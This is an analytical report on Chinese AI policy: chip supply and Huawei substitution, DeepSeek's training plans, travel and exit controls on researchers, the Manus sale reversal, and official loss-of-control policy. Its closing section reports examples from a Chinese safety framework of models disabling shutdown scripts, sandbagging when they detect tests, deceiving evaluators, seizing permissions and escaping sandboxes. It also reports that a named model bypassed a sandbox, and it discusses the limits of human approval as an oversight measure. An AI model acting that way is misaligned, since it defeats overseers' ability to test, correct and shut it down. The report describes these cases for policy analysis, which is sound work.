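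Chinese companies still want the hardware. At the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. Some developers rent Nvidia chips in other countries instead, although a US rule of November 2026 now restricts that too.

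### What Huawei can supply

Chinese chipmakers have taken a large share of the market from Nvidia. According to the research company IDC, suppliers shipped 2.008 million AI accelerators (chips for training and running AI models) in China in the first half of 2026 (Baptista and Pan, 2026, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier to 678,000, or 34% of the total. Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, or 28%. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Together with Huawei, these Chinese suppliers had 47%.

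These are shares of units, not of computing power. If every Nvidia chip did twice the work of any other, Nvidia's 34% of the units would provide about half of the computing power. IDC did not say whether its Nvidia figure included smuggled chips. Much of the growth was in chips other than graphics processors. That category includes chips designed to run trained models, so domestic chips' share of training is probably lower than 47%.

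Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's newest. The table's specifications come from two Tom's Hardware articles, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* and *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ calculations per second. The table's figures are for calculations with 4-bit numbers, a low-precision format that saves time and memory.

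| | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960DT, due early 2027 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, in PFLOPS | 2 | 4 | 35 for training, 50 for inference |
| Memory, in gigabytes | 144 | 288 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 4 | 9.6 | 19.2 to 22 |

On paper, it would take about 18 of Huawei's 950DT chips to match one Rubin chip in training. To compensate, Huawei links many chips into a "supernode", tightly enough that they can work almost as one machine. Huawei says customers have deployed over 1,000 supernodes based on the older 910C chip (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). The newer Atlas 950 should scale up to 8,192 chips, but the system Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024.

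Huawei also cannot make enough chips. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, Huawei admitted in September 2026 that its capacity did not meet domestic demand, and it raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing a shortage of components. US controls on chipmaking equipment are partly responsible, as they have delayed the mass production of Chinese AI chips by years, according to RAND. US policy therefore still limits the supply of chips to a developer that switches from Nvidia to Huawei.

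### Why training is harder to move than inference

A chatbot company can divide its users among many groups of chips, each running its own copy of the model. If one group fails, another can serve its users. The company can therefore move inference to Huawei hardware gradually and keep its Nvidia chips as a backup.

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work on the same calculation. At each step, every chip processes some of the text, and then the chips exchange results to update the shared weights before the next step begins. If one chip takes 12 seconds over a step that the others finish in 10, the others wait two seconds for it. Slow links between the chips also delay every step.

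Stability matters more as the run gets longer. A Chinese training run of the largest size in 2026, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take 10,000 Ascend 950DT chips roughly 77 days:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 6.7 million seconds

Here 10¹⁵ is the chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second, and 0.3 is the assumed fraction of that speed the system achieves. If each chip fails on average once every 1,000 days, a cluster of 128 chips would have a failure about every eight days, while a cluster of 10,000 would have ten a day. After a failure, engineers usually have to go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the lost work. A chip that is reliable enough for inference could therefore make a training run of this size very slow.

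The software is also harder to replace. Developers have written most of their training code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which has routines that make efficient use of its chips. Huawei offers an equivalent called CANN, as well as MindSpore, a framework for building and training models that competes with the American PyTorch. A developer who moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to rewrite or adapt the routines, check that they still give correct results, and then make them fast. Inference needs fewer of these routines because it doesn't update the weights. Huawei has also changed the basic architecture of its chips with the 950 series, so code written for the 910C may need major changes too.

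RAND reports that the Chinese government promotes MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle, and funds two smaller chip companies, Denglin and Moore Threads, to develop alternatives to CUDA. In 2025 RAND judged the Chinese software too immature to fully replace its Western equivalents.

### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

DeepSeek is the best test of the policy, because it is one of China's strongest developers and officials reportedly pressed it to switch early. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips and had persistent technical problems. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, and R2 was delayed.

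In June 2025, TechNode (2025) relayed another account of the delay from The Information, which blamed US restrictions on the H20 and added that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, was unhappy with R2's performance. The first account attributes the delay to Beijing's push for independence, and the second to US export controls. Both rely on anonymous sources, and both could be true, since a company short of H20s would have had more reason to try Ascend.

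DeepSeek has since moved to Huawei in stages, starting with inference. In August 2025 it said the number format of its V3.1 model suited Chinese chips that were about to be released. When it launched V4 in April 2026, chips from Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon could run the model immediately. Previously only Nvidia had managed this, and other chipmakers had usually needed months, according to the market research company TrendForce (2026).

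It is less clear what DeepSeek has trained on Ascend. According to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), V4's technical report says that DeepSeek used both Nvidia and Huawei hardware to check its method of spreading the model across many chips, but that does not mean it trained V4 on both. Quartz (2026) reports that Huawei said its processors played a part in the training, but that nobody outside the companies knows how large a part.

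Other teams have used Ascend for post-training, the shorter stage that refines a model after its main training on text. The Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter version of V4 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper, gives more detail about a test on the smaller V4-Flash, in which 128 chips completed all 800 steps without skipping any or producing invalid numbers.

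The run succeeded, but it was small. Each step used 128 pieces of text of up to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on more than 32 trillion, nearly 40,000 times as many. The test shows that the software works and that a small cluster can remain stable, but it gives little evidence of how thousands of chips would perform over months.

DeepSeek now seems to be preparing for a run of that kind. In September 2026 it published programming libraries for Ascend and said it had worked with Huawei on a supernode of 128 Ascend 950 chips. It also promoted TileLang, an open-source programming language it considers simpler than CUDA, as a basis for "independent, self-controlled" software, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that the company plans to install at least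 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. That is equivalent to more than a quarter of the AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, so other developers may have to wait for theirs.

In November a Chinese financial newspaper reported that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the 950 as the core training hardware. The newspaper relied on unnamed industry sources, and DeepSeek could still go back to Nvidia chips, as it did with R2.

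### Whether independence is worth the delay

RAND describes the choice as a trade-off between near-term progress in model development and longer-term resilience to sanctions. An engineer who spends six months adapting code to Ascend is not using that time to improve the model. RAND attributes the trade-off to limited access to computing power. Beijing's import limits make it worse, because a developer with plenty of H200s could train its next model on them while a separate team adapted the code to Ascend.

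The case for accepting the delay depends on how likely a worse interruption is. Suppose moving to Huawei chips now would delay a developer by six months, and losing access to Nvidia chips unprepared would delay it by two years. If moving early prevents the entire two-year delay, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a cut-off is above 25%. Given how often US policy has changed, a Chinese official could reasonably put the chance higher. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that developers who have already adapted to domestic hardware will have a head start. He expects the gap with the leading US models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to supply restrictions over time.

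American arguments for selling the chips also support Beijing's case. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, defended the H200 sales as good for the American technology ecosystem. If they are right, each H200 a Chinese developer buys makes it a little harder for Huawei to catch up.

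The case against the policy is strongest when Huawei has more orders than it can fill. Guaranteed demand helps a chipmaker with spare capacity, but if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, keeping out 600,000 H200s leaves developers with less computing power and puts no more Ascend chips into Chinese data centres in the short run. Supporters could reply that scarcity pushes developers to adapt their software and lets Huawei charge prices that pay for new factories. Both benefits are plausible, but officials could get much of the first by letting in more H200s on condition that buyers also adapt their models to Ascend.

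The early push for DeepSeek to train on Chinese chips is also hard to defend if the Financial Times account is right. The company lost time on hardware that was not ready, then still trained on Nvidia. What its engineers learned may have helped with V4, but they could have learned much of it from smaller experiments. The July 2026 guidance to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference would have been a better policy in early 2025. Its weakness in 2026 is that officials have approved so few H200s.

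The policy puts some developers at greater risk than others. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Ascend systems. He called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If DeepSeek trains V5 on Ascend without a long delay, other developers can reuse its libraries, and switching will become easier for all of them. If the run fails again, giving up the H200s in Hong Kong will look like a much greater loss.

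## Control over researchers, founders and company ownership

Chinese developers need foreign suppliers for their best chips, but most of the people who build their models live in China. Officials want to stop those people, and the companies they start, from moving abroad. Since early 2025, officials have reportedly advised AI researchers against visiting the United States, made some ask permission for foreign trips, and stopped two founders from leaving the country. They also forced Meta to give up a start-up it had bought.

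Most of the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. The main exceptions are the order against Meta, which the government announced, and a set of exit and entry rules, which it published.

### Five restrictions that reports run together

Headlines about Chinese "travel bans" cover at least five measures, which leave the traveller with very different amounts of choice.

| Measure | What it means for the traveller | Reported use in AI |
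|---|---|---|
| Advice not to travel | Officials discourage a trip but do not forbid it | Leading founders and researchers, for trips to the US (2025) |
| Duty to report | The traveller tells the authorities but need not wait for an answer | Some engineers at private companies |
| Travel approval | The traveller needs permission before each trip | Leading staff of private companies (May 2026), some of their spouses and children (September 2026) |
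| Surrender of passport | The traveller has to get the passport back first | Some DeepSeek staff (2025) |
| Exit ban | Border officers stop the traveller | Two founders of Manus (March 2026) |

Handing in a passport is legally separate from being under an exit ban, so an engineer who still has a valid passport may learn of a ban only at the airport. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain the difference for public officials. An official who travels without the employer's approval, or fails to return a passport that the employer keeps, has generally broken an internal rule. Border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified them. Another authority can still impose a ban even if the employer has approved the trip.

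It is unclear how far this applies to AI staff at private companies. They reportedly get their travel approval from government agencies, and no published rule specifies the consequences of travelling without it.

### From advice to permission

The first reports, in early 2025, concerned DeepSeek. The technology news site The Information reported that some staff had to hand over their passports, and Zhejiang officials reportedly also screened investors and warned headhunters away. These measures made it harder for employees to leave, for competitors to recruit them, and for outsiders to gain influence through ownership. The published accounts don't say how many staff the passport rule covered, so it could have been a few people or most of the research team.

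The screening did DeepSeek little harm at the time, because its founder's hedge fund financed the company. It could do much more harm to a start-up that needs outside money to train its next model.

The advice against visiting the US dates from about the same time. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times from May 2026, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the authorities told top AI founders and researchers to avoid the country but did not ban visits outright. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* dates the advice to March 2025 and gives the reported reasons as data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of talent. Some private-sector engineers already had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need approval.

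Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring people who do advanced AI work to get approval. Its unnamed sources said officials had notified start-up founders, researchers and executives, and the article named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. Officials were choosing people for their importance to the country as well as their seniority or employer. Bloomberg could not establish how many people were on the list, or how senior or specialised someone had to be to be included. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to its questions.

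In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, carried by The Business Times, 2026). Two of the unnamed sources said officials had notified "several people". It is unclear whether the requirement applies to the families of everyone who needs approval. The extension closes a gap. Without it, an executive whose family had already moved to California could get permission to attend a conference there and not come back.

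For years the government has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, and placed similar limits on their families. State companies are known to hold their senior executives' passports. In 2023 Reuters reported tighter limits on private trips by civil servants and employees of state-linked companies, and more scrutiny of their foreign contacts, according to Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad*. In 2026 the government extended travel approval to private companies.

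The older travel restrictions on nuclear scientists are easier to justify, because these scientists work for the state on secret research and usually know this before taking the job. An engineer at an AI start-up may have joined a private company that publishes its research and gives away its model weights, and learned only years later that she needed permission to travel, even for a holiday.

### The exit and entry rules

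The State Council published a regulation on exit and entry on 31 July 2026, and it took effect on 15 September. The official text appears in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a newsletter's bilingual copy with an edited machine translation. Article 4 allows the authorities to ban Chinese citizens from leaving on three grounds:

| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
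|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or the person's provincial government | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | Not stated |

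The technology ground matters most for AI, and press accounts have often described it too broadly. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) says the rules specifically target people working in batteries, rare earths and AI, but Article 4 does not name any industry. Outlook India says the authorities can impose exit bans on people for possessing sensitive knowledge, but the text also requires a violation. Song and Guan conclude that a person's occupation or employer is not enough for a ban. An engineer could therefore face a ban for emailing controlled training code to a friend in Canada, but not merely for knowing the code.

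The Japanese export-control body CISTEC reads the rule more broadly in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026). In its view, Article 4 provides a clear legal basis for a ban when someone may threaten national security, even if that person has not broken a specific law such as the export-control law. The wording of the technology ground supports Song and Guan's narrower reading, but officials still have wide discretion because the conduct only has to be something that "may" endanger security, the list of relevant rules is open-ended, and the department that alleges the violation also decides on the ban.

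Article 6 requires the department to tell the person in writing about the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision and how to challenge it. The department can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Since a technology ban already rests on a danger to national industrial or technological security, officials could use the exception often. The person would then have no stated reasons to contest, and the ban would have no end date because Article 4 sets no term.

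The authorities could already impose exit bans before this regulation. Song and Guan trace the legal basis to Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013. UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*, a Taiwanese news report, describes frequent and opaque use of "border control" (边控). UDN also says the regulation gives powers to county-level police. That seems right for checking travel documents and identities, but central government departments still control bans on technology grounds.

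Officials told reporters that some people had left China in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad. The immigration authority said in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that tourism, study, family visits and business trips would continue as before. An unnamed professor at a police university told the state newspaper that a ban requires both a violation and a possible danger to security. Experts quoted in the article pointed out that the US and Australia can also refuse passports on security grounds. The comparison is fair for passport refusals, but it does not cover travel approval, which applies to people whom nobody has accused of anything.

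The public reaction also shows that narrow wording may do little to reassure people. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report, describes alarm among ordinary citizens and foreign companies, and quotes a Beijing resident whose social media had filled with warnings about 15 September.

The travel approval that Bloomberg described began months before the regulation, and Song and Guan say the regulation creates no new system of exit approval, so the regulation is not its source. The regulation also doesn't automatically extend restrictions to applications by relatives. AI researchers therefore face both the published regulation, under which restrictions require a violation, and a separate, unpublished approval system that reportedly covers people simply because they are important.

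The published rules could still expand. In October 2026, MOFCOM proposed adding AI to its catalogue of restricted technology exports. If it does, the sale of a company like Manus could need a licence, and a founder who sold without one would have broken the kind of rule Article 4 mentions.

### How officials undid the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that does tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post report. The company launched Manus in March 2025, then rebranded Manus as a Singapore company that summer and laid off staff in China. Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* adds that the company kept only its core technical staff and ended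 its services in China.

Prior explains the move partly as a way around US investment restrictions. American policy therefore helped push the company out of China, and Beijing later wanted it back.

Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it had bought Manus. Reuters put the price at about $2 billion, though the companies never disclosed the final terms. At first it was unclear whether Beijing would claim authority over a deal that had technically taken place abroad, according to *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, a June 2026 Bloomberg article in The Straits Times. Chinese officials did claim authority, and spent months investigating possible breaches of technology export controls.

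Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows* cites a March 2026 Financial Times report that the authorities had barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China during the review. CISTEC identifies one of them as the chief executive, a post held by Xiao Hong. These were exit bans in the strict sense, and officials imposed them six months before the new regulation took effect.

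On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office for security reviews of foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. The authorities gave no specific reasons. The commerce ministry's spokesman said only that the government supported cross-border business as long as companies followed Chinese law and procedures.

By then the two companies had begun to merge. Manus staff had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore, and Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly Sequoia China, had received their share of the money. At the start of June, Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. The three founders, Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao, looked for about $1 billion to help buy the company back. In August, Manus told users that it would delete certain data created since the acquisition.

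Manus became independent again on 1 September 2026. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had bought it back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) cites a June report by The Information that Manus might become a joint venture incorporated in China, but it is unclear whether it did.

The founders' position is also unclear. In August the Financial Times reported that the authorities planned to lift the travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to UDN's *Manus將恢復獨立營運 創辦人旅行禁令傳擬解禁*. No one has publicly confirmed that he was free to leave.

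The exit bans probably did much to make the order effective. Chinese regulators had limited power over an American buyer and a company based in Singapore, but they could keep two founders in China. Tencent, one of the largest shareholders, also had good reason to cooperate because it does most of its business in China. If this is right, moving a company's headquarters abroad gives little protection while its founders still visit China and its investors still depend on the Chinese market.

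Officials recovered the company, but not everything Meta had learned in the roughly five months before it separated the two businesses' systems. Deleting user data does not remove an engineer's memory of how Manus plans a task or recovers from a mistake. Nobody has shown publicly how much of this Meta absorbed, or how much it would have learned anyway by using the product.

Manus did better after the reversal than its founders might have feared. Five weeks after regaining independence, it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026). Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that the company also began hiring for the Chinese market it had abandoned. This is close to an ideal outcome for Beijing, but a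 less famous start-up might not find investors willing to match a foreign buyer's price.

The case also led officials to limit US investment in sensitive technology companies, according to Bloomberg. Founders therefore have fewer potential foreign investors and buyers. Song and Guan advise companies to take particular care when they relocate a core team or undergo a change of control that transfers technology abroad, and Manus did both within six months.

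### Whether the restrictions keep knowledge in China

Beijing's strongest argument for restricting travel concerns knowledge that people carry in their heads. Competitors can learn what worked from DeepSeek's papers, but an engineer also remembers which experiments failed, how the team cleaned its data and what went wrong when it tried to train on Huawei's chips. A rival that hired her could avoid months of mistakes. Requiring approval for travel makes such a hire less likely, at least for the people on the list, because recruiters have fewer chances to meet them abroad and officials can refuse a trip that looks like an attempt to move abroad.

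Travel restrictions do much less to stop technology from leaving China by other routes. Chinese developers publish papers and open weights for anyone to study. Song and Guan warn companies that cloud storage, remote access and conversations may also transfer controlled technology across the border, and border officers cannot inspect these. A researcher in Hangzhou can pass on secrets by video call. The restrictions are much better at preventing the loss of a researcher's future work than of what the researcher already knows.

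Isolation also makes it harder for a country that is behind to catch up. China's best models trail the best American ones, so a Chinese researcher at a conference in San Francisco may learn more about unpublished methods than she reveals. The officials' caution makes more sense in areas where Chinese developers lead or are level, such as training good models with little computing power, because researchers there have more to give away.

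In 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and roughly a quarter had some experience at a US institution. China can evidently train enough people at home to staff a leading laboratory, so it depends less on returning emigrants than it once did.

The finding does not measure how many researchers would leave if they could, because the sample of DeepSeek employees excludes anyone who had already gone to work for an American company. A career spent entirely in China does not prove that someone wants to stay, but it suggests that many of these people had other reasons to stay before officials restricted their travel.

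The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were in 2025. Some of the other 13 may have gone to third countries, so at most about two a year moved back to China. The exit restrictions of 2026 come too late to keep people like these, most of whom left as students or young researchers.

A basic weakness of selecting people by importance is that officials cannot identify most future stars before they leave, even if their list can keep an established star in China. A 22-year-old who goes to California for a doctorate probably needs no approval because she is not yet a strategic asset, and she may be working for OpenAI by the time she becomes one.

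### Leaving earlier and staying away

The restrictions could even encourage young researchers to leave China sooner. Bloomberg suggests that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying and leaving earlier in their careers. Promotion at a company such as DeepSeek now brings a risk of losing the freedom to travel, which gives them a reason to leave before they are promoted. Founders can learn a similar lesson from Manus. If moving a company abroad after its first success is too late, the safest plan is to start it abroad, with foreign investors and no office in China.

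A Chinese researcher in the US who is considering a three-year job in Beijing must now ask whether she could leave again, and whether her children would need permission to visit their grandparents in Canada. Prior quotes Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, who thinks that restricting skilled people will do more harm than restricting capital. "You cannot easily replace a process engineer who cannot board a plane", she says, or one who turns down a job abroad for fear of an indefinite ban. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, expects the wider controls on people and money to erode confidence and speed up the capital flight they are meant to stop. Both are predicting effects on the whole economy, and neither offers data on AI researchers.

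The approval rule adds to China's pool of talent only if it keeps more researchers in the country than it deters from returning or prompts to leave early. Suppose that 200 experienced researchers need approval, that ten of them would otherwise emigrate each year, and that the rule stops eight. Suppose also that 15 equally good researchers would normally return from abroad each year. The gain disappears if the rule deters eight of them, or if it deters four and prompts four promising engineers to leave before it applies to them. Carnegie's figures suggest that returns were already rare, in which case the rule does better because there are fewer returns to lose.

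These numbers are invented. Officials have not published the size of the list, and nobody has measured departures or returns since May 2026. Refusing a trip keeps a researcher in China immediately, while a student's decision not to return may not affect a company's results for five years, so early evidence will probably make the policy look more successful than it is.

The state also offers rewards. In 2023 Reuters reported that Qiming, a programme to recruit scientists from abroad, typically paid signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and helped recruits buy homes. Public research money, subsidised computing and a large domestic market can make China attractive to people who care more about building something than about where they live. Regulators also reportedly assured Manus that its operations would not suffer once it had separated from Meta.

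The rewards and restrictions partly work against each other. Bonuses persuade researchers to come for a few years, but the need for travel approval makes a short stay riskier. Officials are also more likely to restrict a returnee's travel as her work becomes more valuable. At present, a researcher considering an offer from Beijing can find out the size of the bonus but not whether accepting it will lead officials to restrict her travel. Published criteria for approval, a time limit and a right of appeal would reduce that risk while still allowing officials to block some departures.

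## Keeping advanced AI under human control

The restrictions on researchers and companies are based on the assumption that AI does what its owners want, which Chinese officials no longer take for granted. Since 2024 they have repeatedly warned about 失控 (loss of control), but mostly in guidance rather than rules. Before launching a chatbot, a developer must show the CAC that it gives acceptable answers, but no published rule requires the developer to show that the model can't break into a power company's network or help someone make a biological weapon.

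### How loss of control entered official policy

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee published a decision on reform, which China Media Project read as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. That September TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this was the first time China had explicitly described a loss-of-control scenario in such a framework.

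The second version, in September 2025, said this might begin with a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in the system's intelligence. TC260 also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle addressed threats to human survival, including AI "breaking loose". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing official concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

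TC260 released a third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and the CAC has posted the text on its website. The table compares the three versions.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A future AI might gain resources, copy itself and seek power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Also a present problem, with examples of models that disobeyed |
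| Principle on the subject | None | "Preventing loss of control" | Kept, with a new emphasis on agents |
| Grading of risks | None | General principles | Five grades |
| AI agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | Separate risk category and a management framework |

The entry on grading in version 2.0 comes from SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a European standards newsletter. The five grades in version 3.0 come from OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean column.

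TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now lists disobedience as an ordinary model defect, next to made-up facts, which is the biggest change in this version. It warns that, to finish a task, a model may seize system permissions without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In the examples it gives, some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after being ordered to shut down. Others detected that they were in a test and performed worse on purpose. Some broke out of their test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 took these examples from industry reports, so they don't show that Chinese officials have seen such behaviour in their own tests.

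The preface also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development through models that learn and improve themselves, and that people may fail to predict or control the results. Yet the document makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI safety governance. It also lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software as a safety risk. Counting the uses of 安全 ("safety" or "security") would therefore greatly overestimate how much of the text concerns AI that disobeys.

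### What the leaders want

When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, he called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI always under human control (Xi, 2026, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*). He had already asked for most of this at the Politburo session of April 2025. In Shanghai he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He also told other countries not to stretch the concept of national security in AI, which seems to be a complaint about US export controls.

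On 31 July an NDRC spokesman repeated Xi's list of monitoring, warning and emergency response and promised faster work on an AI law, according to etnet's *發改委：加快推動國家人工智能應用中試基地布局建設* (2026). TC260 then copied Xi's sentence on human control almost word for word into Framework 3.0. This shows that officials have to take the subject seriously, although a speech places no binding duty on developers.

Chen Yixin, the state security minister, was more worried about American AI. The Straits Times reports that in an article of 13 September he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as potentially serious threats to the computer systems that run China's essential services. ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026) adds that he asked for closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and civil and military uses. He warned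 of dangers including disinformation, data leaks, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

If an American model attacks a Chinese power grid because an American told it to, the model is under human control. China's best protection against such an attack is stronger network defence, which does little to keep Chinese models under human control. Chen's article is therefore better evidence of concern about a rival's capabilities than of concern about humans losing control of AI.

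Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, came closer to that sense on 1 September when she called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, so the problem isn't confined to American models.

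### Rules for agents

Officials have gone furthest in controlling agents, which can do damage directly because they act on files, accounts and other software. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on agents. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and should keep the final say.

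The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk, but the term may be less dramatic than it sounds. The Tsinghua CISS glossary distinguishes two meanings of 失控: a system fails to follow its rules or its user's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An agent that deletes a company's contracts while tidying a folder is out of control in the first sense, even if staff can still switch it off. Most of the measures in the guidelines suit this kind of failure, whereas the scenarios in the first two frameworks involve people losing the ability to manage a system. The ability to block an agent would help with both.

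Framework 3.0 has an appendix on managing agents, which OhmyNews compares to a personnel department. An organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. A person approves high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and shuts down any of its processes still running. An agent that pays invoices, for example, could read the invoices and prepare the transfers, but an accountant would have to release the money.

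This approach does not depend on the agent's good behaviour. If the agent tries to pay the wrong supplier, the accountant can still stop it. But the approach works only while the agent stays inside its permissions, and TC260's own examples include models that found flaws in their environment and escaped. Human approval also becomes less reliable with repetition, since an accountant who approves 300 transfers a day will probably stop reading them.

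The guidelines are official policy, but press accounts mention no penalty for developers that ignore them. The government has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the world's first such standard. A mandatory standard would be much stronger than the guidelines or the recommended standard on generative AI, but its effect would depend on its tests and how regulators enforce them.

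### Benchmarks, planned standards and existing law

The industry ministry is working on a safety benchmark, a set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that one of the ministry's research centres invited companies and experts on 13 July to help build it. The tests will combine automated attacks with human review and cover 31 risks in five categories. The six main dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness.

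None of the six is about dangerous capabilities. The national standard that companies use for filing lists 31 risks, and none of those involves deception or self-copying either, so the ministry may be building a better test for much the same list. Companies join voluntarily, and so far a low score has no legal consequences. That could change if the ministry or state customers began asking for scores before buying a model.

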